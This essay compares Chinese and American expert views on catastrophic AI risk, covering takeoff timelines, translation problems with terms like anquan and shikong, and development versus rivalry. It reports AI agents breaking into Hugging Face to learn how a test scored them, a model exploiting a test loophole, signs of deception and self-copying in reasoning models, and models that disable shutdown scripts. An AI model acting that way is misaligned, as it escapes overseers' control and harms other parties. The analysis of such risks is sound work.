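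A more useful survey would compare American and Chinese experts who do the same job. Its organisers would choose authors at random from the same conferences, group them by whether they work at a university, a company or a safety group, and ask separately about each step in the argument for catastrophic risk. These questions would cover whether capable models will deceive their testers, whether people can always switch a system off, and whether a failure could spread beyond one company. Experts in the two countries might be equally worried on average but doubt different steps.

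Researchers could learn something from published texts without waiting for a survey. They could take a random sample of papers and interviews about advanced AI from each country, translate them into one language and remove names and places. Readers would then rate how seriously each author takes the risk of losing control of AI. Random selection would include engineers who are rarely quoted, and hiding the country would keep readers from dismissing a Chinese scientist's caution as propaganda or an American's alarm as marketing.

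## Do the two sides disagree about the facts?

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, thinks people in China worry less about AI threatening humanity mainly because they expect the most dangerous systems to arrive later. If he is right, experts in the two countries could agree on how dangerous such systems would be but disagree on whether anyone needs to act now. Forecasts from 2026 support part of his explanation. Many people who build AI in China expect slower progress than the heads of American companies do, but AI researchers worldwide tend to as well.

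### Chan's argument

Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, reasons as follows:

1. The leading American companies concentrate on recursive self-improvement, and their leaders think that a "takeoff", the point at which the loop outruns human control, may be close.
2. Chinese companies also work on recursive self-improvement, but they have fewer advanced chips and progress more slowly.
3. They therefore believe that a takeoff is still a long way off, and Chinese policymakers seem to agree.
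4. A distant danger is not urgent, so the companies try to catch up with the Americans, and the government concentrates on supply chains and on spreading AI through the economy.

A shortage of chips could well slow a takeoff, because an AI that does AI research has to test its ideas, and many of the tests involve training a model. A company with a thousand automated researchers and few chips could not test most of their ideas. Chinese developers describe a similar problem for human researchers. Bloomberg's *China AI Leaders Warn of Widening Gap With US* quotes Lin Junyang, who was leading Alibaba's Qwen models in January 2026, saying his team was "stretched thin" because serving customers used most of its computing power, while OpenAI could devote a massive amount to research. At the same event, translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Lin estimated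 that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China.

But a chip shortage in China would delay a takeoff only in China, and an American system that escaped everyone's control would endanger people in Shanghai too. Chinese experts therefore have reason to base their sense of urgency on progress in the faster country, as Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, seems to do. In *巨浪已来* ("The great wave is here"), a letter to his staff dated 11 July 2026, he noted that leading foreign companies were preparing clusters of one or even two million chips. He thought the clusters' real purpose was probably to let models train themselves.

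Chan could reply that people judge the pace of a technology by what they see at work. In a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026), some engineers at top Chinese laboratories said an existential threat looked distant because the technology was still young and they trailed the Americans by months or more. This supports Chan, but the report doesn't name the engineers, and Chan names no Chinese researcher who holds the view he describes. Severin Field also interviewed a professor who reported scepticism on Weibo about an intelligence explosion, but that is similarly weak support.

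*How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (Qian, 2026) gives a different reason why Chinese scientists might expect slower progress. Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI policy, finds that they tend to think human-level intelligence requires interaction with the physical world, whereas American laboratories expect software to improve software. A robot that learns in real kitchens and factories can't speed up its training as easily as a program that writes its own practice problems. In a passage Thompson quotes, Qian suggests that each country imagines a route to AGI that suits what it already has, since China makes robots but lacks chips and the United States is in the opposite position.

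Evidence can settle whether AI needs a body. If software-only systems keep taking over more of AI research, the case for the slower route through embodiment will weaken.

### Two invented experts

Expectations about timing can greatly affect an expert's estimate of the risk. Suppose an American and a Chinese expert both think that if a takeoff happens, there is a 10 percent chance that people will lose control of AI. The American thinks a takeoff by 2035 is 60 percent likely, and the Chinese expert thinks it is 10 percent likely. The risk from a takeoff by 2035 is then 0.6 × 0.1 = 6 percent for the American and 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent for the Chinese expert. A pollster who asked only for the final figure would find the American's estimate six times as high, even though the two agree on how dangerous a takeoff would be.

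The gap between the two estimates also depends on the date chosen. If the Chinese expert sees a 60 percent chance of takeoff by 2060, their estimate of the risk by that year is 6 percent, the same as the American's by 2035. Chan's argument can therefore explain why someone sees no need for a pause this year, but it gives no reason to be calm about the next generation.

A third invented expert gives a takeoff the same probability as the American does, but puts the chance of people then losing control at only 1.7 percent. This expert's total, like the Chinese expert's, is therefore about 1 percent. New evidence that progress is speeding up would alarm the Chinese expert but leave the third nearly as calm as before. Surveys that ask for a single probability, as AI Impacts' extinction question does, can't distinguish the two.

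AI could also escape control without a takeoff. If *T* is the chance of a takeoff, *a* the chance of losing control if it happens and *b* the chance of losing control if it doesn't, the total risk is *Ta* + (1 − *T*)*b*. If both of the original experts set *b* at 2 percent, the American's total becomes 6 + 0.8 = 6.8 percent and the Chinese expert's becomes 1 + 1.8 = 2.8 percent. The American's estimate is then about two and a half times the Chinese expert's, down from six times, and almost two-thirds of the Chinese expert's estimate comes from scenarios without a takeoff.

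### Forecasts from the same months

Chinese and American forecasts differed most in the winter of 2025–26. Colville contrasts the long waits predicted by Ya-Qin Zhang and Alibaba's Wu Yongming with statements from Anthropic and OpenAI that superintelligence would arrive by 2027 or 2028. According to Qian's essay, Dario Amodei said in January 2026 that AI might do most or all of the work of software engineers within six to twelve months. Sam Altman's target for an AI that can build its own successor was 2028.

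By the summer, the people running Chinese laboratories no longer sounded alike. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who is now Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in June that AI was a "long game" whose second half had just begun. Wallstreetcn's *姚顺雨首次亮相腾讯大会* (2026) reports that he compared the present to the 1970s, when personal computers appeared. He wants to build a long-term AGI organisation in China. NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China’s AGI Push* reports his optimism alongside a recent warning from Anthropic that models were approaching the point of improving themselves without human oversight.

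Five weeks later, Tang wrote that AI training AI had "already taken shape". He said models now write their own code, prepare their own data and train themselves. He announced a two-year programme called "Touch High". Its goals include fully self-training systems that can rewrite their own code inside a secure test environment, so that their progress is no longer limited by the physical limits of human engineers. In January he had told the Beijing meeting that the gap with the United States "may actually be widening".

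| When | People at Chinese companies and universities | American companies |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025–26 | Wu Yongming, Alibaba: AI will not surpass humans for "a very long time"; Ya-Qin Zhang, Tsinghua: at least 20 years to match them | Anthropic and OpenAI: superintelligence by 2027 or 2028 |
| June–July 2026 | Yao Shunyu, Tencent: a "long game"; Tang Jie, Zhipu: AI training AI has taken shape | Anthropic: models are approaching unsupervised self-improvement |
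| November 2026 | Tang Jie: self-improvement is a critical path to AGI and creates new risks for human oversight | Alexandr Wang, Meta: "Superintelligence is arriving" |

The November statements come from *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) and Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*. The article about Wang adds that no AI system has yet developed its own successor without people, and that nobody can be sure one will. Neither Tang nor Wang gave a date, but both treated recursive self-improvement as a serious prospect that raises questions about human control.

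Everyone in the table except Zhang speaks for a company that needs investors. Tang's letter was nominally internal, but it was also addressed to "partners who care about the future of AI", and it appeared three days after some of Zhipu's early shareholders became free to sell their shares. Anthropic was preparing its own stock market listing when Amodei warned in September that a Chinese lead in AI would be gravely dangerous. Some founders may promise fast progress partly to raise money, and others may stress the long term partly to keep staff patient.

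The American companies are the outliers in the table, if anyone is. Zhang does not expect AI to match humans before the end of 2045, about three years after the date by which researchers worldwide, in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, saw a 50 percent chance of a similar milestone. The two questions differ, but the dates suggest that Zhang is close to the middle of his profession. An American professor who shares his timeline would be no more alarmed about the next five years than he is, so some of what Chan describes as a difference between countries is probably a difference between a few companies in California and everyone else.

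Scientists within each country also disagree about whether AI self-improvement can work at all. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a September 2026 paper in which researchers in China sort AI systems into five levels. A system at the top level could become "the last AI built by humans". Thompson reports that Chinese researchers are publishing more papers about this level, at which an AI could govern its own improvement.

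The paper also gives reasons for doubt. The computing costs could outweigh the gains, and people would still need to check that each new model was better at the job and hadn't just learned to exploit the test. In an experiment earlier in the year, an AI system spent four rounds improving the training of a language model and produced only modest gains. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist in London, told the site that the idea of AI building ever better AI by itself was "nonsense". His view on this question differs more from Silicon Valley's than Tang's does.

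### AGI without superintelligence?

The real disagreement may be about how far AI will go. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes Chinese AI companies as increasingly "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming but not that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will follow. Someone with that view might worry about AI taking the jobs of accountants and programmers but not imagine a system that could outwit every government.

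This would explain calm about extinction better than Chan's argument does, because it would apply even to people who expect AGI within five years. jacquesthibs offers it only as an impression and cautions that opinion can shift quickly. The post's evidence includes a remark by Tencent's chief AI scientist, who called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". He could have meant that it is obvious and inevitable, or that it is unremarkable.

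Tang's letter is strong evidence against the description, at least for Zhipu. He wrote that the road from general intelligence to superintelligence is already laid and that the wave is irreversible. He also expects AI to acquire self-knowledge and eventually reach consciousness. His definition of AGI is close to what most people would call superintelligence, since it requires the combined intelligence of all humanity and the ability to produce something as original as the theory of relativity.

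To support his claim, Tang borrowed an argument from a Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI*. Suppose no single AI ever becomes smarter than a person, but the number of running copies grows tenfold every year, from about a thousand to 100 million in five years. The copies would all share one underlying model, think a hundred times more efficiently than now and pass on what they learned effortlessly. According to the argument, they would together amount to a superintelligence.

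The argument depends on computing power growing fast enough to run all those copies. This suggests that if Tang is right, the country with more chips will probably get there first. The argument also assumes that 100 million average minds together can do far more than the best single mind. This is plausible for a task that people can divide, such as searching software for flaws, but less so for one that depends on a single new idea.

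Other Chinese statements are mixed. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told investors that products could wait until "truly generalized and convincingly superior intelligence" arrived, according to ChinaTalk's *10 Takeaways from Q3*. He also wants to at least double the size of every department in pursuit of AGI, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*. He clearly expects something better than people, though "superior" need not mean far superior. Columnists for Yicai Global, a Shanghai business news service, were more cautious in *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?* (2026). They saw leading institutions turning their attention to superintelligence but thought numerous obstacles remained between it and AGI. Wu's "very long time" fits jacquesthibs' description best.

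Zhipu's chief executive also seems to have signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which suggests he thinks it is possible. The description may fit Alibaba and Tencent, which sell AI to hundreds of millions of existing customers, better than it fits Zhipu and DeepSeek.

### Do American laboratories see more danger?

Qian told the Wall Street Journal that because progress is faster in the United States, people in American laboratories "may see more dangerous things" than people in Chinese ones. If some behaviour appears only above a certain level of ability, staff at the leading laboratory will see it first and be frightened before anyone else.

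The lead is only a matter of months, which limits how much this can explain. Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, in April 2026. By August, Zhipu said it had matched that ability. A think tank quoted in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* didn't expect a comparable Chinese model until February 2027. The lag is therefore about four months by the company's account and ten by the think tank's. Qian has also written that evaluations over the past year consistently put Chinese models months behind.

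If the lag fully explained the difference, Chinese engineers would be about as worried now as American engineers were last year. The lag could not explain a gap of decades between forecasts, but it could still matter a great deal if the most alarming behaviour had appeared only in the last few months.

Engineers also have to look for dangerous behaviour to see it. In the same interview, Qian said that Chinese researchers lack the American culture of evaluating what AI does to society. SemiAnalysis found that Chinese companies publish few safety results, so even a model that hid its abilities in a test might attract little attention outside the company that built it. Yao Shunyu said in January that people in China prefer problems that someone has already shown to be solvable, and searching for a kind of failure that nobody has seen before fits that preference poorly.

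Yao Shunyu is a counterexample to the idea that exposure to leading American models produces alarm. He worked at OpenAI before he joined Tencent, and he still talks mostly about patience, products and cheaper models. Plenty of people left American laboratories equally unworried, and one career doesn't show what the average researcher would conclude. A survey could test this idea by comparing Chinese researchers who have worked at a leading American laboratory with colleagues of the same age and speciality who haven't. If seeing the strongest models matters, the returnees should be more worried. But those who chose to leave might have been less worried to begin with, so the survey would also need to ask why they left.

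### Evidence that both countries have

Researchers on both sides now have much of the same evidence about dangerous behaviour. In 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory tested both Chinese and Western models. It found that most reached its early-warning zone for persuasion and that some reasoning models showed warning signs of self-copying and deception. An American laboratory could dispute where the Chinese researchers set the thresholds, but it couldn't easily dismiss the results as applying only to Chinese models.

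The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and the milder incident with Moonshot's Kimi K3 gave both sides evidence that did not come from a planned risk study. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the break-in and concluded in August that OpenAI's agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test scored them.

Experts can agree on every detail of these events and still disagree about what they mean. METR's finding fits the view of Alibaba's engineers that a model trained hard towards an imperfect goal will find shortcuts. It also fits Stuart Russell's fear that a much more capable model with a badly chosen goal would do far worse. A sceptic can point out that people noticed the agents and stopped them, and someone more worried can reply that OpenAI's own staff didn't notice at first.

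ChinaTalk reports that Chinese state media presented American safety warnings as hypocritical and spoke of "the American disease". On that reading, the break-in shows that American companies are reckless and provides little evidence about AI in general. The Kimi K3 case is weak evidence against this reading. A Chinese company trained that model, but exploiting a loophole inside a test is much less serious than breaking into another company.

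Shared evidence may not bring the two sides closer, even when they interpret it the same way. Suppose the break-in persuades both invented experts that the risk of losing control after a takeoff is 15 percent, not 10. Their risk from a takeoff by 2035 rises from 6 and 1 percent to 9 and 1.5 percent, so the gap between them widens from 5 points to 7.5. Suppose instead it persuades them that the risk of losing control without a takeoff is 4 percent, not 2. Their total risk rises from 6.8 and 2.8 percent to 7.6 and 4.6 percent, so the gap narrows from 4 points to 3.

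The second case is closer to what happened in July, which involved no takeoff. It also gives people who expect slow progress a reason to worry about today's agents. Chinese officials have largely responded in this way, paying more attention to agents that escape a test than to superintelligence.

### Did Chinese opinion move?

Chinese officials spoke more openly about runaway AI after the break-in. Chan writes that state media covered the break-in widely and that a senior official of the Cyberspace Administration cited the American incidents when warning of "extreme loss of control". Within two months, TC260 included a similar case in version 3.0 of its Framework. In November, the Party journal *Qiushi* warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

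Tang is one of the few Chinese company leaders whose statements from before and after the incident can be compared. In his July letter, he wrote that "extreme safety governance" was the part of the new programme he most wanted to stress. He said that superintelligence and the work of aligning it with human interests had to advance together, and that this urgency was not groundless. The incident can't have prompted the letter, which is dated five days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The letter does mention a leading foreign model whose developer had delayed its full release because of the risks. Tang's November remark about new risks for human oversight repeats a concern he already had.

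Tang's promises deserve some skepticism. He planned to devote resources on the order of ten billion, presumably yuan (about $1.4 billion), to finding out how models reach their decisions. That is roughly six times the annual revenue rate Zhipu had reported for its main model service in March. Zhipu had also broken its Seoul promise. Tang's letter is good evidence that he takes the problem seriously enough to want his staff and investors to know it, but weaker evidence of what the company will spend.

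The most visible reaction among ordinary researchers that autumn was against American warnings. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level code at DeepSeek, published an essay that spread widely online. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* translates parts of it. Liu expected AI to match or surpass his own work within six months to a year, a timeline as short as Amodei's. But he feared that a few companies would control the strongest AI, and he did not want Anthropic to be one of them. Commenters on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported him, and some dismissed Amodei's talk of major risks as alarmism.

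Liu's essay is evidence against Chan's explanation, because Liu expects rapid progress in his own field and still fears the companies. He says nothing about loss of control, perhaps because he thinks it unlikely or because the struggle over who owns AI seemed more pressing. His essay appeared the day after Amodei called for slower development and continued limits on chip exports to China. That proposal probably influenced the comments more than the break-in two months earlier did.

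The official statements that followed the July incident should not all be attributed to it. TC260's yearly warnings about loss of control began in 2024. Mythos had already alarmed Beijing in April, and Chan describes another shock, when an American security company used AI to build an experimental tool that could rapidly take over WeChat accounts. The *Qiushi* article appeared three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. Chinese models were also becoming more capable all year, which would have raised concern even without an incident.

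The break-in almost certainly changed the examples that Chinese officials use. TC260 could hardly have described a model escaping a test and entering real systems in that way if nothing similar had happened. It is harder to tell whether the officials became more worried, since a dramatic incident also gives people a safe occasion to say what they already believed. A survey that asked the same Chinese researchers the same questions in June and October 2026 could have separated greater worry from greater willingness to speak, especially if it had asked about escaped agents and superintelligence separately. If the incident mattered, concern about agents should have risen more than concern about superintelligence. No such survey exists, and the researchers who posted most loudly in September were reacting to Amodei.

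## Do they use the same words for different things?

On 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping told Donald Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should work together on the dangers of AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that he wanted to guard against AI's "safety risks". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying he wanted to prevent "security risks". Both versions evidently translate the same sentence, with "safety" and "security" both standing for the word *anquan* (安全).

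Washington had tightened its rules on access to advanced chips three days earlier. An American who read "security risks" that week might have thought of spies and hackers, while "safety risks" suggests machines that go wrong. The Chinese term covers both, and Xi may well have meant both.

### Anquan, and the English pair

*Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) describes the problems Chinese engineers face because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Safety is about whether a system harms its surroundings, and security is about whether threats in the surroundings harm the system. Engineers check safety with hazard analysis and security with models of possible attackers. In Chinese, "safety-security co-assurance", a method for checking both together, translates as something like "safety-safety joint assurance".

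Zhao, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers claim to have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker bypasses the check on software updates and changes how the car's sensors react. This is a security problem, but it invalidates the makers' safety claim. If the review documents call everything an *anquan* problem, reviewers may ask only whether the list of hazards was complete, and not ask for evidence about attackers.

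He proposes using *anbao* (安保), a word Chinese speakers associate with guards and protection, for security, and keeping *anquan* for safety. He would leave the names of existing laws and standards alone. But he also says that Chinese researchers already know the difference and lack only an easy way to express it, so his paper is better evidence that the shared word is inconvenient than that it confuses their thinking about catastrophic risk. The Chinese word even works better in one important case. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it was a safety failure for OpenAI and a security failure for Hugging Face, and *anquan* covers both.

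Guo and Zhang (2026) go much further in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, claiming that governments using the same vocabulary are regulating different things. They measured how strongly words were associated within 15-word windows of official texts from 2023 to 2025. Their measure, normalized pointwise mutual information, is 0 for words that appear together only as often as chance predicts and 1 for words that always appear together. The word most strongly associated with *anquan* was "stability" (0.24). For "safety", it was "robustness" (0.38) in the American texts and "health" (0.52) in the European Union's.

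The American result is weak. It probably rests on a single use of "robustness", which appears in exactly 15 windows, the same number in which a word used once would appear. Guo and Zhang's published figures also imply that the American texts came to only about 2,000 windows, compared with about 6,200 for the Chinese texts. The American texts include a Biden executive order that Trump has since revoked. The link between *anquan* and stability is firmer, because "stability" is used about nine times, nearly always close to *anquan*.

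Even a solid result would show only which topics officials write about most often. One country's laws might mention "fire" mostly in connection with forests and another's mostly in connection with high-rises, but firefighters from both countries could still mean the same thing by the word.

The English word "safety" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a chatbot doesn't insult its users or that humanity survives. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when the government gave national security and crime a more central place in its work. Ordinary Chinese doesn't show the change, because both names contain *anquan*. The American institute also dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

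In Washington, "security" often implies protection against a rival. Wasil and Durgin quote four senators who warned in 2024 that "foreign adversaries" could misuse powerful AI and threaten American national security. Many in Congress count China among those adversaries, so a Chinese official whom Americans invite to cooperate on "AI security" could reasonably ask whose security they mean.

### Out of control, and controllable

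*Shikong* (失控), the usual Chinese for "loss of control", is an everyday word that can describe a car on ice, a crowd, a political situation or someone's temper. When China's foreign ministry said in September 2026 that countries should strengthen safeguards to prevent AI "from getting out of control", the Chinese word was most likely *shikong*. A translator could as easily have written "to prevent loss of control", which AI researchers in California would have recognized as their own technical term. "Getting out of control" could also refer to reckless companies or a flood of fake videos.

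The opposite of *shikong* is *kekong* (可控), "controllable". But in the phrase *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), usually translated as "independent and controllable", *kekong* means free of dependence on foreigners. Xi used both senses in an April 2025 address to the Politburo. He wanted AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", meaning that people stay in control of it, and he wanted China to build an "independent and controllable" base of AI hardware and software, so that Washington can't cut off its supply of chips.

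Sometimes the context doesn't make clear which sense is meant. An official of China's national computer emergency team said that version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework should foster a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable AI development ecosystem", in the translation that Geopolitechs published. "Controllable" describes an ecosystem here, which people can't switch off as they could a machine, and version 2.0 also covers supply chain security, so the word could refer to human oversight, domestic supply or both. An American who took the sentence as evidence of concern about runaway AI might be misreading a statement about industrial policy.

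### Explosion, AGI and "derivative" risks

Context usually makes clear whether *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发) means an intelligence explosion or a boom in AI. *Baofa* is used for volcanic eruptions, outbreaks of war and market booms, whereas a bomb's explosion is *baozha* (爆炸). Wasil and Durgin quote, in English, a warning from computer scientists at Peking University that an "intelligence explosion" would be catastrophic by default. Whichever Chinese word the scientists used, they were clearly not describing a boom in chatbots. The greater risk is mistaking a boom for an intelligence explosion. If a stockbroker's report forecast a *baofa* in AI, a careless translator could turn a prediction about sales into one about runaway machines.

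The term "AGI" is easier to misread. The usual Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), also means "general-purpose AI", which could describe any modern chatbot. When the Politburo called for attention to its development in April 2023, English versions commonly said "artificial general intelligence", which could suggest that China's leaders had joined a race to build machines that match people. The measures that the Beijing city government issued a month later to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng* dealt with computing power, training data, large models and their uses. By contrast, Tang Jie of Zhipu uses AGI to mean a system with the combined intelligence of all humanity. "AGI" in a translated policy document is therefore weak evidence that its drafters expect human-level AI. American senators also had no agreed definition of AGI in 2024.

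Translators render *neisheng* (内生), the Framework's word for risks that arise inside the technology, as "inherent", "intrinsic" or "endemic". They render *yansheng* (衍生) as "derivative", but when the foreign ministry's spokesman mentioned both terms in September 2026, they appeared in one English report as "inherent and secondary risks".

The Framework classes AI's escape from human control as a "secondary" risk, which means only that the danger arises indirectly, through how people use AI. According to Geopolitechs, the category also includes job losses, data centres' electricity use and the damage to students' creativity from relying on AI. An American reader could take "secondary" to mean minor and conclude that Beijing thinks losing control of AI matters about as much as electricity use. Version 3.0 also treats a model that disables its own shutdown script as an inherent risk, so an English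 reader has to look in two places to find out what Chinese drafters think about loss of control.

### What is the US-China dialogue called?

Two days before he received Xi in Washington in September 2026, Trump announced that his administration would call AI "super intelligence", or SI, in official communications, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. He thinks the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. Quoting the White House's fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the two countries established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and that both leaders agreed to use the new term.

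Beijing did not confirm the agreement about the term. In Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China "respects their choice of the term" and that the parties could talk further "to seek consensus", which implies that the two leaders had not already reached one. The Straits Times reports that China neither confirmed nor denied Trump's remark that Xi "seemed to like" the new name.

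Xinhua's own list of results included an "AI dialogue", according to NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*. The following Monday the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, spoke of the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still calling it a dialogue "on SI", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). At most, the record shows that Beijing accepted Washington's right to say "SI" while continuing to say "AI" itself.

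Researchers use "superintelligence" for a system that does not yet exist, while the White House uses it for all AI, and this could cause misunderstandings. Sputnik's Chinese service translated the American term as *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能), the term Chinese scientists use for the hypothetical system. A Chinese reader might think that Washington had finally agreed to talk about machines that could overpower humanity. In 2025, Andrew Yao signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Someone who read it with the White House's meaning in mind would think it called for a ban on all AI, including chatbots.

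The scope of the new incident channel also depends on what "SI" means. If "SI incidents" involve superintelligence in the researchers' sense, none has happened and the channel may never be used. If SI means AI, a chatbot that gives bad tax advice might qualify. Bessent has been more specific, saying he expects the talks to cover agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons. The leaders discussed superintelligence again in Shenzhen but not its definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), though BigGo is a news aggregator and a weak source for what happened in the meeting.

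The American and Chinese governments also use the same phrases to mean different things on subjects other than AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* argues that they differently define "strategic stability", the phrase from their May 2026 summit. Diplomats often accept such phrases because each side can explain them at home in its own way.

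### Attempts at a common vocabulary

Experts from the two countries have tried to agree on terms. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's centre for international security and strategy produced a glossary through their dialogue on AI and national security. Experts could easily use such a glossary to settle what "SI" covers or to warn translators against using "secondary". It is less useful when a term has no settled meaning in one language, as with *shikong* in Chinese writing about AI. Similarly, Zhao knows of no widely accepted Chinese equivalent for "assurance", meaning the tests, audits and arguments that justify trust in a system, and he says the national standard on AI terms doesn't supply one.

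The *International AI Safety Report*, to which Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Zeng Yi contributed, describes events instead of relying on labels. Its 2025 edition defined loss of control as AI coming to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". This excludes the recoverable failures that China's ministries meant in their May 2026 policy on agents. If writers in both countries kept "loss of control" for the severe case and called the recoverable kind a malfunction, much of the confusion over *shikong* would go away. Even with this definition, the report's contributors disagree about how likely the severe case is.

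The 2025 edition of the *Singapore Consensus* takes a similar approach to "control". It divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. It uses "control" to mean monitoring a system and intervening when necessary, and researchers can test whether they are able to do both.

Governments have been vaguer. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, which warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". That wording could cover a chatbot that misreads a question. In 2024 the United Nations General Assembly described safe, secure and trustworthy AI as human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical and inclusive, among other things. That list is too general to help a laboratory decide whether a model is safe to release.

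### Which humans, and control of what?

A glossary would remove a disagreement that comes only from translation, but not one where both sides understand the sentence and still want different things. One way to tell which kind it is is to replace the shared phrase with a description of what should happen and ask whether both sides still agree. "AI must remain under human control" is a good sentence to test this way, because Xi, American officials and scientists in both countries all endorse something like it.

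In Washington in September, Xi said that people should keep *guankong* (管控), roughly "management and control", over AI technology, and called for joint efforts to prevent its misuse. Chinese officials also use the word for handling disputes with other countries, and it suggests continuous administration more than an off switch. The Framework uses the plainer word *kongzhi* (控制). Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed in Shenzhen to keep people involved whenever SI makes a military decision, and not to let it carry out major military actions on its own. Xinhua's account of Xi's remarks does not limit them to military matters.

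| Who | Which humans | Control of what | Against which threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi, Washington, September 2026 | Humanity, in practice governments | AI technology as a whole | Misuse |
| Bessent, after the Shenzhen meeting | Military decision-makers | Major military actions | AI acting on its own in war |
| TC260, Framework 3.0 | Users, developers and regulators | Models and agents | Models that resist shutdown or deceive testers |
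| Scientists at Ditchley, 2023 | Governments | A dangerous system and all its copies | Systems that escape human control |

The entries are partly interpretation, since none of these speakers answered the three questions directly. But they show that a government could fully keep Bessent's promise while an AI lab in the same country lost control of its most capable model.

Who agrees depends on the specific statement. Both governments back the principle that a person must decide on any use of nuclear weapons, which Joe Biden and Xi affirmed when they met in Peru in November 2024. At Ditchley, Yao and Stuart Russell supported a statement, in English and Chinese, that governments must be able to shut down a dangerous AI system and every copy of it. The scientists plainly meant the same thing, but the two governments have made no such promise to each other.

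The two governments would disagree sharply over the statement "Regulators must be able to stop a chatbot from giving forbidden political answers". Chinese rules already require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and an American law of that kind would probably violate the constitutional protection of free speech. This disagreement does not come from translation. When China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned of threats to "ideological security" in September 2026, the word for security was again *anquan*, but no American laboratory's safety team works on protecting an official ideology.

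But Chinese writers do not always have ideology in mind. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, objects to Western commentators who claim that American safety researchers protect humanity while China protects only the Party. Her November 2026 column appeared in the *Financial Times* and, in Arabic, in the Emirati newspaper *Al Bayan*. Her best evidence is a September report on frontier AI risks that has links to the Cyberspace Administration, the regulator whose magazine carried Chen's article. The report covers attacks on power, transport and health systems as well as a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence. Sacks thinks a reader could mistake it for an American or European memo.

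Differences in wording explain a good deal of the distance between official texts, but little of any gap between scientists. Yao and Russell have signed the same specific demands in both languages, and several days of negotiating each text would probably have exposed a mistranslation. Wording probably matters more for ordinary researchers, who have never had to agree on a text with a foreign colleague. Many of those who say they work on *anquan* or on safety mostly filter chatbot output, so asking them about "AI safety risks" would reveal little about their views on loss of control. Asking whether people will always be able to shut down every copy of a model would reveal much more, and the question translates easily.

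## Do development goals and rivalry explain the gap?

In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that China also fears an AI doomsday but wants to catch up with the United States first. If so, experts in the two countries could agree on the danger, mean the same thing by it, and still want different policies.

The claim combines two motives that predict different behaviour. A country that mainly wants growth needs useful, cheap AI and could do a lot with existing models, while one that mainly fears a rival needs models at least as good as the rival's, so every advance abroad is a reason to speed up.

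### Development and security together

Chinese officials sum up their approach with the phrase *tongchou fazhan he anquan* (统筹发展和安全), or "planning for development and security together." The Party's Central Committee made it a guiding principle of the five-year plan that began in 2021. Xi Jinping has called security the precondition of development and development the guarantee of security. In its 2023 measures on generative AI, the CAC committed the state to giving the two equal weight.

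The formula treats the goals as supporting each other, so officials never have to say which comes first, and almost any policy fits it. In 2023 companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules. In August 2025 the State Council issued its AI Plus plan (人工智能+) to spread AI quickly. The plan aims for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, and for China to have an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society" by 2035. According to CNA, Beijing hopes AI will become the new engine of the economy.

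TC260 now warns that agents break rules and take permissions without authorisation. If the mandatory safety standard for agents comes late, officials will have to choose between meeting their adoption target and heeding their own warning, with no guidance from the formula.

AI Plus mostly explains why Chinese officials won't restrict the use of AI, while rivalry better explains their reluctance to slow its development. A hospital or factory can adopt this year's models whether or not next year's are much better. If Beijing cared only about growth through adoption, a pause in building more capable models would hurt China less than it would hurt the United States, whose leading companies earn their money from having the best model. Better models would still help China, since today's agents make too many mistakes for many jobs.

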